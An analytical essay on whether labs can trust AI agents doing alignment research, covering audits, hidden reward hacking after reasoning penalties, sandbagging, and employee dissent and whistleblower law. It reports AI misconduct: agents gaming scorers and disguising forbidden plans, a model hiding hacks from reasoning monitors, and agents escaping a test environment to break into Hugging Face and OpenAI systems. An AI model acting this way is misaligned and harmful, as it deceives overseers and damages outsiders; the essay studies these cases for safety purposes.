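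B could behave like this without a hidden goal. If its training rewarded only passing tests, it got no reward for careful work on tasks without tests.

A small audit can solve the lab's problem. If an expert examines 20 randomly chosen results from each model's unchecked work, they should find about one bad result for A and eight for B. If the lab rejects any model with four or more bad results, it will wrongly reject A about 1.6% of the time and wrongly accept B about equally often. The lab can therefore learn that B is careless by checking 40 results instead of all 600, and knowing this gives it a selfish reason to prefer A.

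### When auditing stops helping

Twenty audits are enough here only because B's faults are so common. If B ruined one unchecked task in 1,000, the lab would need about 3,000 audits to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case (by the rule of three).

An audit also counts only the faults that the auditor recognises. If the expert recognised all of A's bad results but only one in eight of B's, the audit would count about one bad result for each model, and B would look as trustworthy as A.

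Training can make this problem worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that when people reward work that looks right to them, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones they don't notice. Suppose 40 out of 100 unchecked results from B are bad, and auditors can recognise half of those. The lab then trains B on the audits until the recognisable errors disappear. Only 20 out of 100 results are now bad, but B passes every audit, so the lab has lost its evidence that anything is wrong.

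Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py". The name could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer who carefully read the code inside the file could easily miss this.

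Finally, a model may behave differently when it expects an audit. OpenAI has published reasoning from a model that had been told not to use code. The model considered whether anyone would know if it did, reasoned that a monitor could see the code it ran, and decided to obey. An audit would have shown that the model followed its instructions, but little about what it does when it thinks nobody can see.

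Auditors can help by choosing which results to check only after the agent has finished, so that it can't know in advance which ones they will pick. But a model might still learn that auditors rarely check certain kinds of work.

### Which research is easy to check

Some research needs few audits because ordinary tests reveal most faults. The table lists four kinds of work, from easiest to hardest to check. A kernel is a small program that does calculations on a chip, and training loss measures how badly a model predicts text.

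| Research task | How the lab can check it | Rough cost of checking | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a kernel faster | Run the old and new versions and compare speed and output | Minutes on one chip | Wrong answers on unusual inputs |
| Lowering training loss | Train a model and test its predictions on new text | Hours for a small model, weeks for a large one | Test text that leaked into training, or skills that loss doesn't reflect |
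| Designing an experiment | Ask experts to review the design, or repeat the experiment | Days of expert time | A sound experiment that answers the wrong question |
| Arguing that a model is safe | Ask experts to weigh the evidence and look for gaps | Weeks of expert time, often without agreement | Dangers that nobody thought of |

Labs can therefore select very strongly for fast kernels and only weakly for sound safety arguments. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One would expect such a gap if labs find it much easier to train models on work they can verify.

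Bowkis and colleagues similarly distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can verify success and agree on the answer, from "fuzzy" ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. They add that a fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, even if they would struggle to state the rule they use. The dangerous tasks are those where people's judgement errs in a consistent direction, because training on it teaches the model the same mistake.

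Models can still do poorly on work that is easy to check. Inference code is easy to test, yet OpenAI's agents succeeded on only 25% of the tasks that involved it. But the lab at least knows about these failures, so it can throw away the bad code and train the next model to do better.

Mistakes in experimental work often come to light later, even if nobody audits it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that 19th-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. Mistakes in AI research can surface much faster. If an agent wrongly reports that a new training method works, the next model trained with that method may fail to improve. If the lab can trace this failure back to the agent's report, it has another reason to prefer a model like A.

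Labs can't safely rely on this correction for safety arguments, because a lab might not discover that its argument was wrong until a misaligned model does something harmful. Bowkis and colleagues therefore think agents have to get this kind of work right the first time.

### Judging the work and judging the worker

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes auditing a model's output from judging the process that produced it. For example, someone could try to check whether a string theory textbook is accurate by following the physics, but most people could only look into the authors' reputations and the peer review.

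People usually combine checking a worker's output with trusting the worker. Carlsmith, a philosopher, gives the example of reviewing an employee's code. The review may be good enough to catch honest mistakes but not bugs the employee has deliberately hidden. It still works if the reviewer has good reason to think the employee isn't hiding any. With a human colleague, that confidence comes from years of acquaintance and a shared understanding of how people behave. A lab has much less basis for trusting a model it finished training last month.

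Carlsmith suggests two ways to judge the process behind a model's work. The first is to study how its behaviour carries over from easy tasks to harder ones. For example, researchers who can mark physics problems at levels 1 and 2, but not level 3, could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3. The second is to look for the model's motives in its written reasoning or internal workings.

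Both methods have weaknesses. A scheming model could behave well at levels 1 and 2 so that people will trust it at level 3. It could also hold back good work, and an expert who sees that a research proposal is mediocre may not be able to tell that the model could have written a better one. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

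Carlsmith is still fairly optimistic, partly because so much alignment research consists of experiments. He thinks these are about as easy to evaluate as work in biology or physics, where scientists have a good record of telling good research from bad. He is less confident about what he calls conceptual research, such as identifying new threats or assembling a safety case, because people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the methods for judging the conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in arguments and measure which kinds of AI assistance help people find them.

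Carlsmith argues that commercial incentives should help. Reward hacking and sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear, waste time in capabilities research as well as alignment research, so every lab has reason to fix both, and the solutions may carry over to alignment research. But he warns that a lab can try again if a hidden error ruins a training run, whereas an error in the case for releasing a dangerous model might leave no second chance. Labs may also automate research with clear numerical targets first, and learn to judge the rest only when their models are much more powerful.

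A comment on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on alignment. In the long run, a lab can measure progress in capabilities by something objective, such as its revenue from AI, but it has only fallible human judgement to tell it whether alignment research is succeeding. Carlsmith also restates a harsher objection, that training a model to win people's approval might produce good-looking work on most tasks until the model could get more reward by taking control. By then it would be too late for a lab to train the failure away by penalising it.

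Bowkis and colleagues start from a plan much like Carlsmith's and argue that it could fail even if no model is scheming. One reason is that the evidence may be less independent than it looks. Suppose a lab has ten studies that suggest a model is safe, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least 5%. Copies of the same model share weights and training, so they may well make the same assumption in every study. Human researchers share biases too, but a team of people from different backgrounds is probably less uniform than a thousand copies of one agent.

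The disagreement is partly about whether trustworthy behaviour on research that people can check will carry over to research they can't. Carlsmith's planted-mistake experiments could provide some evidence, because the researchers know the right answers in advance. They would be more reassuring about honest errors than about a model that recognises the experiment as a test.

### A penalty on written reasoning

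A model's written reasoning is probably the easiest evidence for a lab to get about how the model did its work. A supervisor can search it for signs of cheating without understanding the finished product. Google found out by accident how easily training can make this evidence less reliable.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small, and its result did not go into any production model. By the end, the model used words related to hacking 61% less often in its reasoning, but features of its solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model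 didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by searching its reasoning for suspicious words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

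Google also looked at a comparable run after it had hidden the model's thoughts. The model's references to hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the first one. The evidence comes from one small run, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger models. But it is a clear case of a lab rewarding what it could see and getting a model that behaved worse while appearing to improve.

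Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy is sensible, but a model could still be under some pressure to hide its hacks. If a lab read the reasoning to find hacks and penalised only the hacks, it would be less likely to find those the reasoning didn't mention, so the model would still do better by leaving them out.

### Experiments on automated alignment research

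Anthropic has tested whether agents can do alignment research when success is measured by a number. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine Claude agents worked on a problem that resembles people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A small, weak model labels some data, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the stronger model to do as well as it would have with correct labels.

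The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed:

score = (result − weak model's result) ÷ (result with correct labels − weak model's result)

If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct labels, a method that reaches 75% closes three quarters of the gap and scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000.

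The agents also found several ways to cheat. On maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could do well without learning anything from the weak model. On coding problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether their score went up. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

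The cheating happened on a task with a precise numerical target, so even checkable work is only as trustworthy as the check. The researchers could still discover it because they understood the agents' methods. They found it much quicker to understand and verify the agents' ideas than to come up with such ideas themselves, but they expect that if labs reward only results, agents will start to produce ideas that are hard to verify.

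Some of the progress carried over to new data, where the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 454*). But when Wen and colleagues tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was only half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspected that they had not adapted the method well enough. They also concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research was shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

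A second experiment, published in August, used stricter checks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in small models. For each behaviour, the agents had to improve on several benchmarks at once, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden. A separate copy of Claude read the agents' code before each run and rejected methods that broke the rules.

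For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A lab can therefore get closer to rewarding real quality by using varied checks and keeping some of them secret.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method also beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, whereas the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150.

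Claude flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In most of these cases, an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The true number may be higher, since Claude was again checking Claude's work.

A less obvious problem was that the check for whether the models had lost other abilities was too weak. After training with the best methods the agents found, all ten models had become worse at following instructions, and five of them lost between 9.5 and 12 points. They still passed, because the test was so small that it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops might have been chance, but it would be odd for all ten models to get worse by chance.

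Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to what a frontier lab would want, in which one Claude model tried to align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it raised the Opus model's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65%, close to the released version's 72%. This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same audit. In the main experiment, the researchers used such an audit only as a test afterwards, which is better evidence that behaviour has really changed.

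The agents in the main experiment made progress partly because each attempt needed only about 30 minutes of training, so an agent could train at most 96 models in its 48-hour limit. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when a model has been working for days. If each test took two days, an agent could try only one method within the same limit. The researchers expect that alignment may then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

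## Can employees refuse or criticise their own lab's model?

During the weeks when almost nobody else can use a new model, a lab depends on its staff to object if something is wrong with it. Everyday faults they report have a good chance of being fixed, because the people who can fix them are colleagues. Employees are much less free to use a rival's model instead, and those who criticise a lab's safety practices may put their jobs and shares at risk.

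### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways people respond when a company or organisation they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. For example, an unhappy customer might switch brands or write to the manufacturer.

When a customer exits, the seller loses money but may not learn what was wrong. A complaint can contain a lot more information, as *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, a discussion of Hirschman's theory, points out. However, Hirschman later explained that he had considered exit generally free, except for people who felt loyal, while complaining, or voice, takes time, effort and perhaps money.

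Loyalty delays exit because loyal members put up with a decline for a while in the hope of reversing it, so voice has time to work. They can still threaten to leave, which gives managers more reason to listen to them.

But voice can weaken when leaving is easy, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and they would also have complained the most. In one of Hirschman's examples, the Nigerian railways lost customers to trucks. Public money covered the losses, so the departures did little to improve the service, and the railways no longer heard from their most demanding customers. Washington Monthly quotes his suggestion that the managers of a "lazy monopoly" may even want to give awkward critics a way out.

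The same thing could happen inside a lab. Suppose 100 engineers use the lab's own coding agent. Twenty demanding engineers each report five faults a month, and the other 80 each report one fault every two months, which makes 140 reports a month. The lab then allows a rival's agent, and 15 of the demanding engineers switch to it. Reports about the lab's agent fall to 65 a month while 85% of the engineers still use it, so a manager might think the lab's agent had improved when it hadn't changed.

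Engineers can switch to a rival's model without leaving their jobs. The 15 who did still work alongside the people who build the lab's agent and can tell them why they stopped using it. Engineers who resign take that knowledge with them, often to a competitor.

### Using a rival's model

In August 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access to Claude. According to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, Anthropic complained that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms of service by using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5.

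OpenAI replied that it had used its access to Claude for standard benchmarking and safety improvements, as Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy*. Engineers can test a competitor's model without preferring it for their own work, so this episode is weak evidence that OpenAI's staff were dissatisfied with their own lab's tools. Briefly's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* adds that OpenAI's API remained available to Anthropic, but that doesn't establish whether Anthropic's engineers used it for everyday coding.

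The evidence about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is clearer. In January 2026, Anthropic stopped xAI's developers from using Claude through Cursor, a coding tool. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, told his team, "We will get a hit on productivity," in an email quoted in Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding*. A lab has little reason to exaggerate how much it depends on a competitor, so the email is good evidence that xAI's engineers found Claude more useful than what they had in-house. Wu added that the loss would push xAI to develop its own coding product, as Hirschman's theory would suggest when exit is no longer available.

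The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* says labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly bar other labs from using their models. By May 2026, xAI was renting computing capacity to Anthropic, but it is unclear whether xAI's engineers had regained access to Claude. Labs can also withdraw permitted access at short notice. According to The State of AI, Anthropic gave the coding company Windsurf less than five days' notice before cutting its access in June 2025, while OpenAI was interested in Windsurf.

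Employers can also limit which AI tools their employees use. A Bloomberg report from April 2026, quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding*, found that Google banned most employees from using Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex because of security concerns. Some Google engineers preferred Claude Code. A former employee said that staff could request an exception if they had a business case, and some teams at Google DeepMind were exempt, including ones working on Gemini. The exemption is sensible because developers who try competing products are more likely to notice what their own lacks. Engineers without an exemption, unlike customers, need Google's approval to use one of these rival tools instead of Google's.

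Meta worries about accidental distillation, or unintentionally training a model on another model's outputs. If its engineers use Claude to build Meta's own coding tools, some of Claude's output could end up in Meta's training data. According to The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026), Meta strictly limited the use of Claude Code and Codex in its applied AI division, and one memo told some teams to pause tasks that used them. Mann, in *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation*, adds that Meta was also trying to stop relying on expensive outside tools.

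Employees can object to limits on using competitors' tools. In February 2026, Amazon engineers protested against limits on Claude Code while the company was promoting its own coding tool, Kiro. They argued that the limits slowed development, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026). In Hirschman's terms, they used voice (complaining to their employer) to ask for exit (permission to use a competitor's tool).

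These reports are individual examples, often based on leaked memos and unnamed staff. They don't show what share of lab employees would use a rival's model if they were free to choose. The bans also make it harder to find out, since heavy use of an in-house model is weak evidence of its quality when staff aren't allowed to use anything else.

### Complaints about the product

Meta uses employees' complaints about its coding agent, MetaCode, to train the agent. The Information reports that Maher Saba, a vice president, asked engineers across the company to write at least one code change a week with MetaCode. When the model gets something wrong, Meta encourages them to fix the mistake and submit the correction. Saba said this feedback had already made the latest version of Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, better at coding, and that the company would also use the corrections to train its next model.

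An outside customer would struggle to have that much influence. When an engineer corrects the model's code, the developers get the faulty code and a version that an expert considers right, neither of which they get from a cancelled subscription. The engineer may also benefit from the improved model within weeks. Anthropic likewise adjusted Mythos Preview's training several times after incidents in internal use.

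But pressure to use a tool doesn't necessarily produce useful criticism. An engineer with a weekly target can meet it by giving the agent an easy job. Suppose 2,000 engineers each submit one change a week, and the agent gets 95% of easy changes right but only 50% of hard ones. Meta would collect 100 corrections a week if everyone picked an easy change and 1,000 if everyone picked a hard one, even though usage would be the same.

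A target can also discourage the more basic complaint that the tool isn't worth using. Engineers can correct a wrong line of code without questioning their managers' strategy, but it's more awkward to say that a rival's agent would do the whole job better, especially if the company has just asked thousands of people to use its own.

### Leaving the company

Resigning is a stronger protest than switching tools, but the employer may still not know what the protest is about. Three current and two former Google DeepMind employees spoke to Fortune (2026) about a series of departures. The employees mentioned cash-heavy offers from rivals, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale and the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Some researchers also disliked the lab's shift from open-ended science towards improving and selling Gemini. A manager who sees people leave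 for several of these reasons can easily conclude that higher pay is the solution.

Departures over safety are ambiguous too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that he couldn't speak for all of the many safety researchers who had left the company, but suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to artificial general intelligence and not ready for the consequences. If he was right, the company was losing the people most likely to object to risky decisions.

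Threatening to leave may work better than leaving. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* is a first-hand account by a former employee who objected to Google's contracts with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The former employee reasoned that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, might listen if a few hard-to-replace people were ready to quit, and thought first of Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. But Dean couldn't keep threatening to resign whenever he disagreed with something. Most employees are easier to replace than Dean, so they would have to act as a group to have similar influence.

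### The price of criticising safety

An engineer who reports that an agent misreads files is helping the company get what it already wants, but a researcher who reports that a model isn't safe enough may be asking the company to delay a launch, restrict its own staff or admit that an earlier judgement was wrong. If managers have heard the concern and disagreed, the researcher may also need to tell someone outside the company.

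Speaking to outsiders can cost an employee a lot of money. Suppose a researcher will receive $2 million in shares only if they stay at the company, and believes that raising a concern outside carries a 5% risk of dismissal. The expected loss is $100,000. If the company then dismisses colleagues in a dispute over outside communication, the researcher might raise that estimate to 15%, making the expected loss $300,000 even though no rule has changed. Reporting a bug might take ten minutes and carry no such risk.

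In 2024, OpenAI employees raised concerns that the company had asked staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, and that staff could lose valuable equity if they spoke out. After protests, OpenAI said it would release former employees from these agreements. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, gave the company credit but warned that staff might still fear dismissal and lawsuits, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

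Hilton had signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. In the letter, printed in full in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, they argue that ordinary whistleblower protection is not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks from AI are not yet regulated.

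It can be hard to tell whether a lab is punishing criticism or a breach of confidentiality. The Decoder reported that OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. The blog post *OpenAI #8* relays Aschenbrenner's account. The main official reason for firing him was a document he had shared with outside researchers, but he said OpenAI told him that a separate memo about security was the reason it fired him instead of just warning him.

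### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI parted with three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. They posted a letter to the company's safety oversight groups on October 8, and OpenAI responded publicly the next day. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports both accounts.

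OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company calling the investigation thorough. OpenAI did not say publicly what information was involved.

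The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

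Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an evaluator more complete information, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. Without seeing the rule and the messages, outsiders can't tell how serious the breach was or whether OpenAI would have treated a product manager the same way.

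The effect of the dismissals on other employees depends only partly on who was right. The researchers feared that what OpenAI had told staff and the public about the dismissals had already made people less willing to disagree openly. Cautious colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong may avoid anything similar, including conversations with evaluators that the company would have allowed. Explaining the rule clearly would reduce this problem, even if OpenAI kept the details of the case private.

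### "Pacing the Frontier"

Many lab employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public warning about AI published on July 28, 2026, without any obvious conflict with their employers. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* emphasises that it does not call for a pause.

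A copy of the list from that day, posted by akrolsmir (2026) as *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that there were more than 1,200 signatures by the next day.

Signing the open letter was relatively safe because senior leaders had signed too, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI also endorsed the aim as a company. Even so, 267 people, or 24% of those on the July 28 list, signed anonymously. They may have feared their managers, or just unwanted attention.

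Some of the 70 comments were more critical than the letter. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely. Jon Wolverton, also at Google, thought competition was forcing labs to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI asked for more transparency about frontier training and internal deployment.

Wang also signed the letter, but that doesn't show that signing contributed to her dismissal, especially since OpenAI had endorsed the letter's aim. The signatories were asking a government to help every lab slow down together if necessary. They were not refusing to use a particular model or asking their own lab to hold one back.

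Staff have also pressured their employers directly. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies not to loosen restrictions on military uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signatories made a specific demand that their own companies could accept or reject. "Pacing the Frontier" had more signatures, but a lab could endorse it without immediately changing anything it did.

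### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, mainly concerns what developers must publish and report. It also protects some employees who warn about danger. A developer may not punish these employees, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe either of two things:

- its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk
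- it has broken SB 53

The employees can report a problem to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague covered by the same protection who has the authority to investigate or correct it. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. If a dismissed employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

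The law partly addresses the complaint in the "Right to Warn" letter, because an employee can report a catastrophic danger even if the company is doing nothing illegal. It also covers risks from developing and using a model, so the danger can come from a model the lab has never released.

But the protection covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who notices alarming behaviour while using an agent probably isn't covered, and neither is a contractor. An older California law protects employees in general when they report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a manager, but that doesn't help if the behaviour is dangerous yet legal.

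The law also counts a risk as "catastrophic" only if there is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident at Anthropic in which an agent shut down other researchers' evaluations would be very unlikely to qualify by itself, although it might be an early sign of something worse.

SB 53's protection for warnings about catastrophic risk doesn't cover telling journalists, the public or an outside evaluator. Korbak was a safety researcher, so the law may have covered his job, but it doesn't list METR as a recipient. An employee who wants legal protection therefore has to take the concern to managers or the government, even when an evaluator already working with the lab would understand it better.

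### Employees in place of customers

Unlike a customer who cancels, an employee who stops using the lab's model does not reduce its sales. The lab may lose some useful feedback, and it may have to pay a competitor for a replacement model. But it can usually disagree with the employee without much harm to itself, unless the employee is very hard to replace or many colleagues also stop using the model.

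This lack of power may not matter much for ordinary faults, because the lab also wants its engineers to work faster. It matters more when the lab gains from ignoring the complaint, as it might if a safety problem threatened to delay a launch. A customer can stop using the model without the lab's agreement. A safety researcher whose complaint has been rejected can stay and accept the decision, resign and leave fewer critics inside the lab, or take the complaint outside with limited legal protection. A lab could give its researchers more power by promising not to punish them for speaking to named evaluators, but it would have to keep that promise even when the evaluators' findings were embarrassing.

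Employees are also poor substitutes for customers when the two groups need different things. The expert insider in the earlier example caught most of an agent's failures, so a higher success rate helped that engineer more than making failures easier to see. The engineer could complain freely, and have every complaint answered within a week, without ever asking for failures to be easier to see, which was the improvement the outside buyer needed most.

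## Who pays when an internally used model causes harm?

An agent used inside a lab can harm people who are neither the lab's employees nor its customers. When Anthropic's model shut down other researchers' evaluations, the company lost its own work and had good reason to prevent a repeat. But if an agent breaks into another firm's servers, that firm has to repair the damage, and the lab may not notice. A lab's own losses give it a motive to be careful even without pressure from customers, but only about the damage it bears itself.

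### The share that falls on others

The delegation formula subtracted the whole loss *L* from an uncaught failure. Suppose a share *s* of that loss falls on outsiders and the lab ignores it. The lab then sees an expected gain of:

*G* = *pB* − *r* − *k* − *dF* − *u*(1 − *s*)*L*

Everyone's combined gain is smaller by *usL*. Economists call a cost like this an externality because it falls on people who had no part in the decision.

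For the expert insider in the earlier example, everything except the last term comes to $146 per task, and the chance of an uncaught failure is 4%. If such a failure costs $10,000, the results are:

| Share of the loss that falls on others | Gain the lab sees | Gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$254 | −$254 |
| 50% | −$54 | −$254 |
| 80% | $66 | −$254 |
| 95% | $126 | −$254 |

A lab that bears the whole loss would do this task by hand. Once outsiders bear more than about 64% of the loss, the lab delegates the task to its model and believes it has gained by doing so.

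A lab that bears only part of the damage its models cause also has too little incentive to pay for safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. At that rate, monitoring a task that uses $50 of computing power would cost $10. If monitoring prevented an average of $30 of damage per task, the benefit would far exceed the cost. But a lab that bears only 20% of the damage would save just $6 for the $10 it spent, so it would leave the monitor off.

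The lab's self-interest still gives outsiders some protection, because safeguards that protect the lab often protect them too. A lab that keeps its agents off the internet so that they can't leak its code also makes it harder for them to attack anyone else. Outsiders are at greater risk from a fault that doesn't harm the lab, since nobody inside has a selfish reason to look for it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

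In July 2026, OpenAI's agents damaged both another company and OpenAI itself. The agents were taking a test, so by Kwon and Casper's definition this was closer to development than to internal use. But the harm is divided between the lab and outsiders in the same way. Customers could not have complained about the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI didn't intend to release it and only a few employees used it.

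ExploitGym tests how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in an environment meant to be isolated, without the usual safeguards, to measure the models' full capabilities.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes earlier warnings. In late May, one of the company's teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about a run of ExploitGym. Staff traced the activity to the agents, but the people on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

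On July 4, the agents' heavy activity knocked out a software service that OpenAI's research environment relied on. This time the company quickly took the service offline, removed the agents' access and blocked the weaknesses it had found, then resumed the tests on July 7.

A day later, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended. They were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer, and the attack was meant to find clues in Hugging Face's systems about how it worked.

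The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13. A few agents recognised that it was wrong and declined to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined. They gained nothing by it, and OpenAI later explained that the check they had been trying to get past wasn't in its own version of the scorer.

Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, KQED reports, and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

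### The attack on OpenAI

Agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's own network. On July 19 they gained administrator control of a research cluster. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate. On July 20 it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

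The table shows who was affected, based on the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Who | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Ran their own code on 41 servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories |
| Some users of Hugging Face | Used credentials that had leaked onto the internet, and copied private data |
| A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company | Took over an application and launched attacks from it |
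| A user of another service, which OpenAI doesn't name | Used the account to store stolen credentials and attack tools |
| OpenAI | Took control of a research cluster and its credentials |
| OpenAI's customers | Nothing that affected their data or service, according to OpenAI |

Most of the others had no say in the test and no contract with OpenAI that covered it. OpenAI's paying customers, who could have punished the company by leaving, were not harmed.

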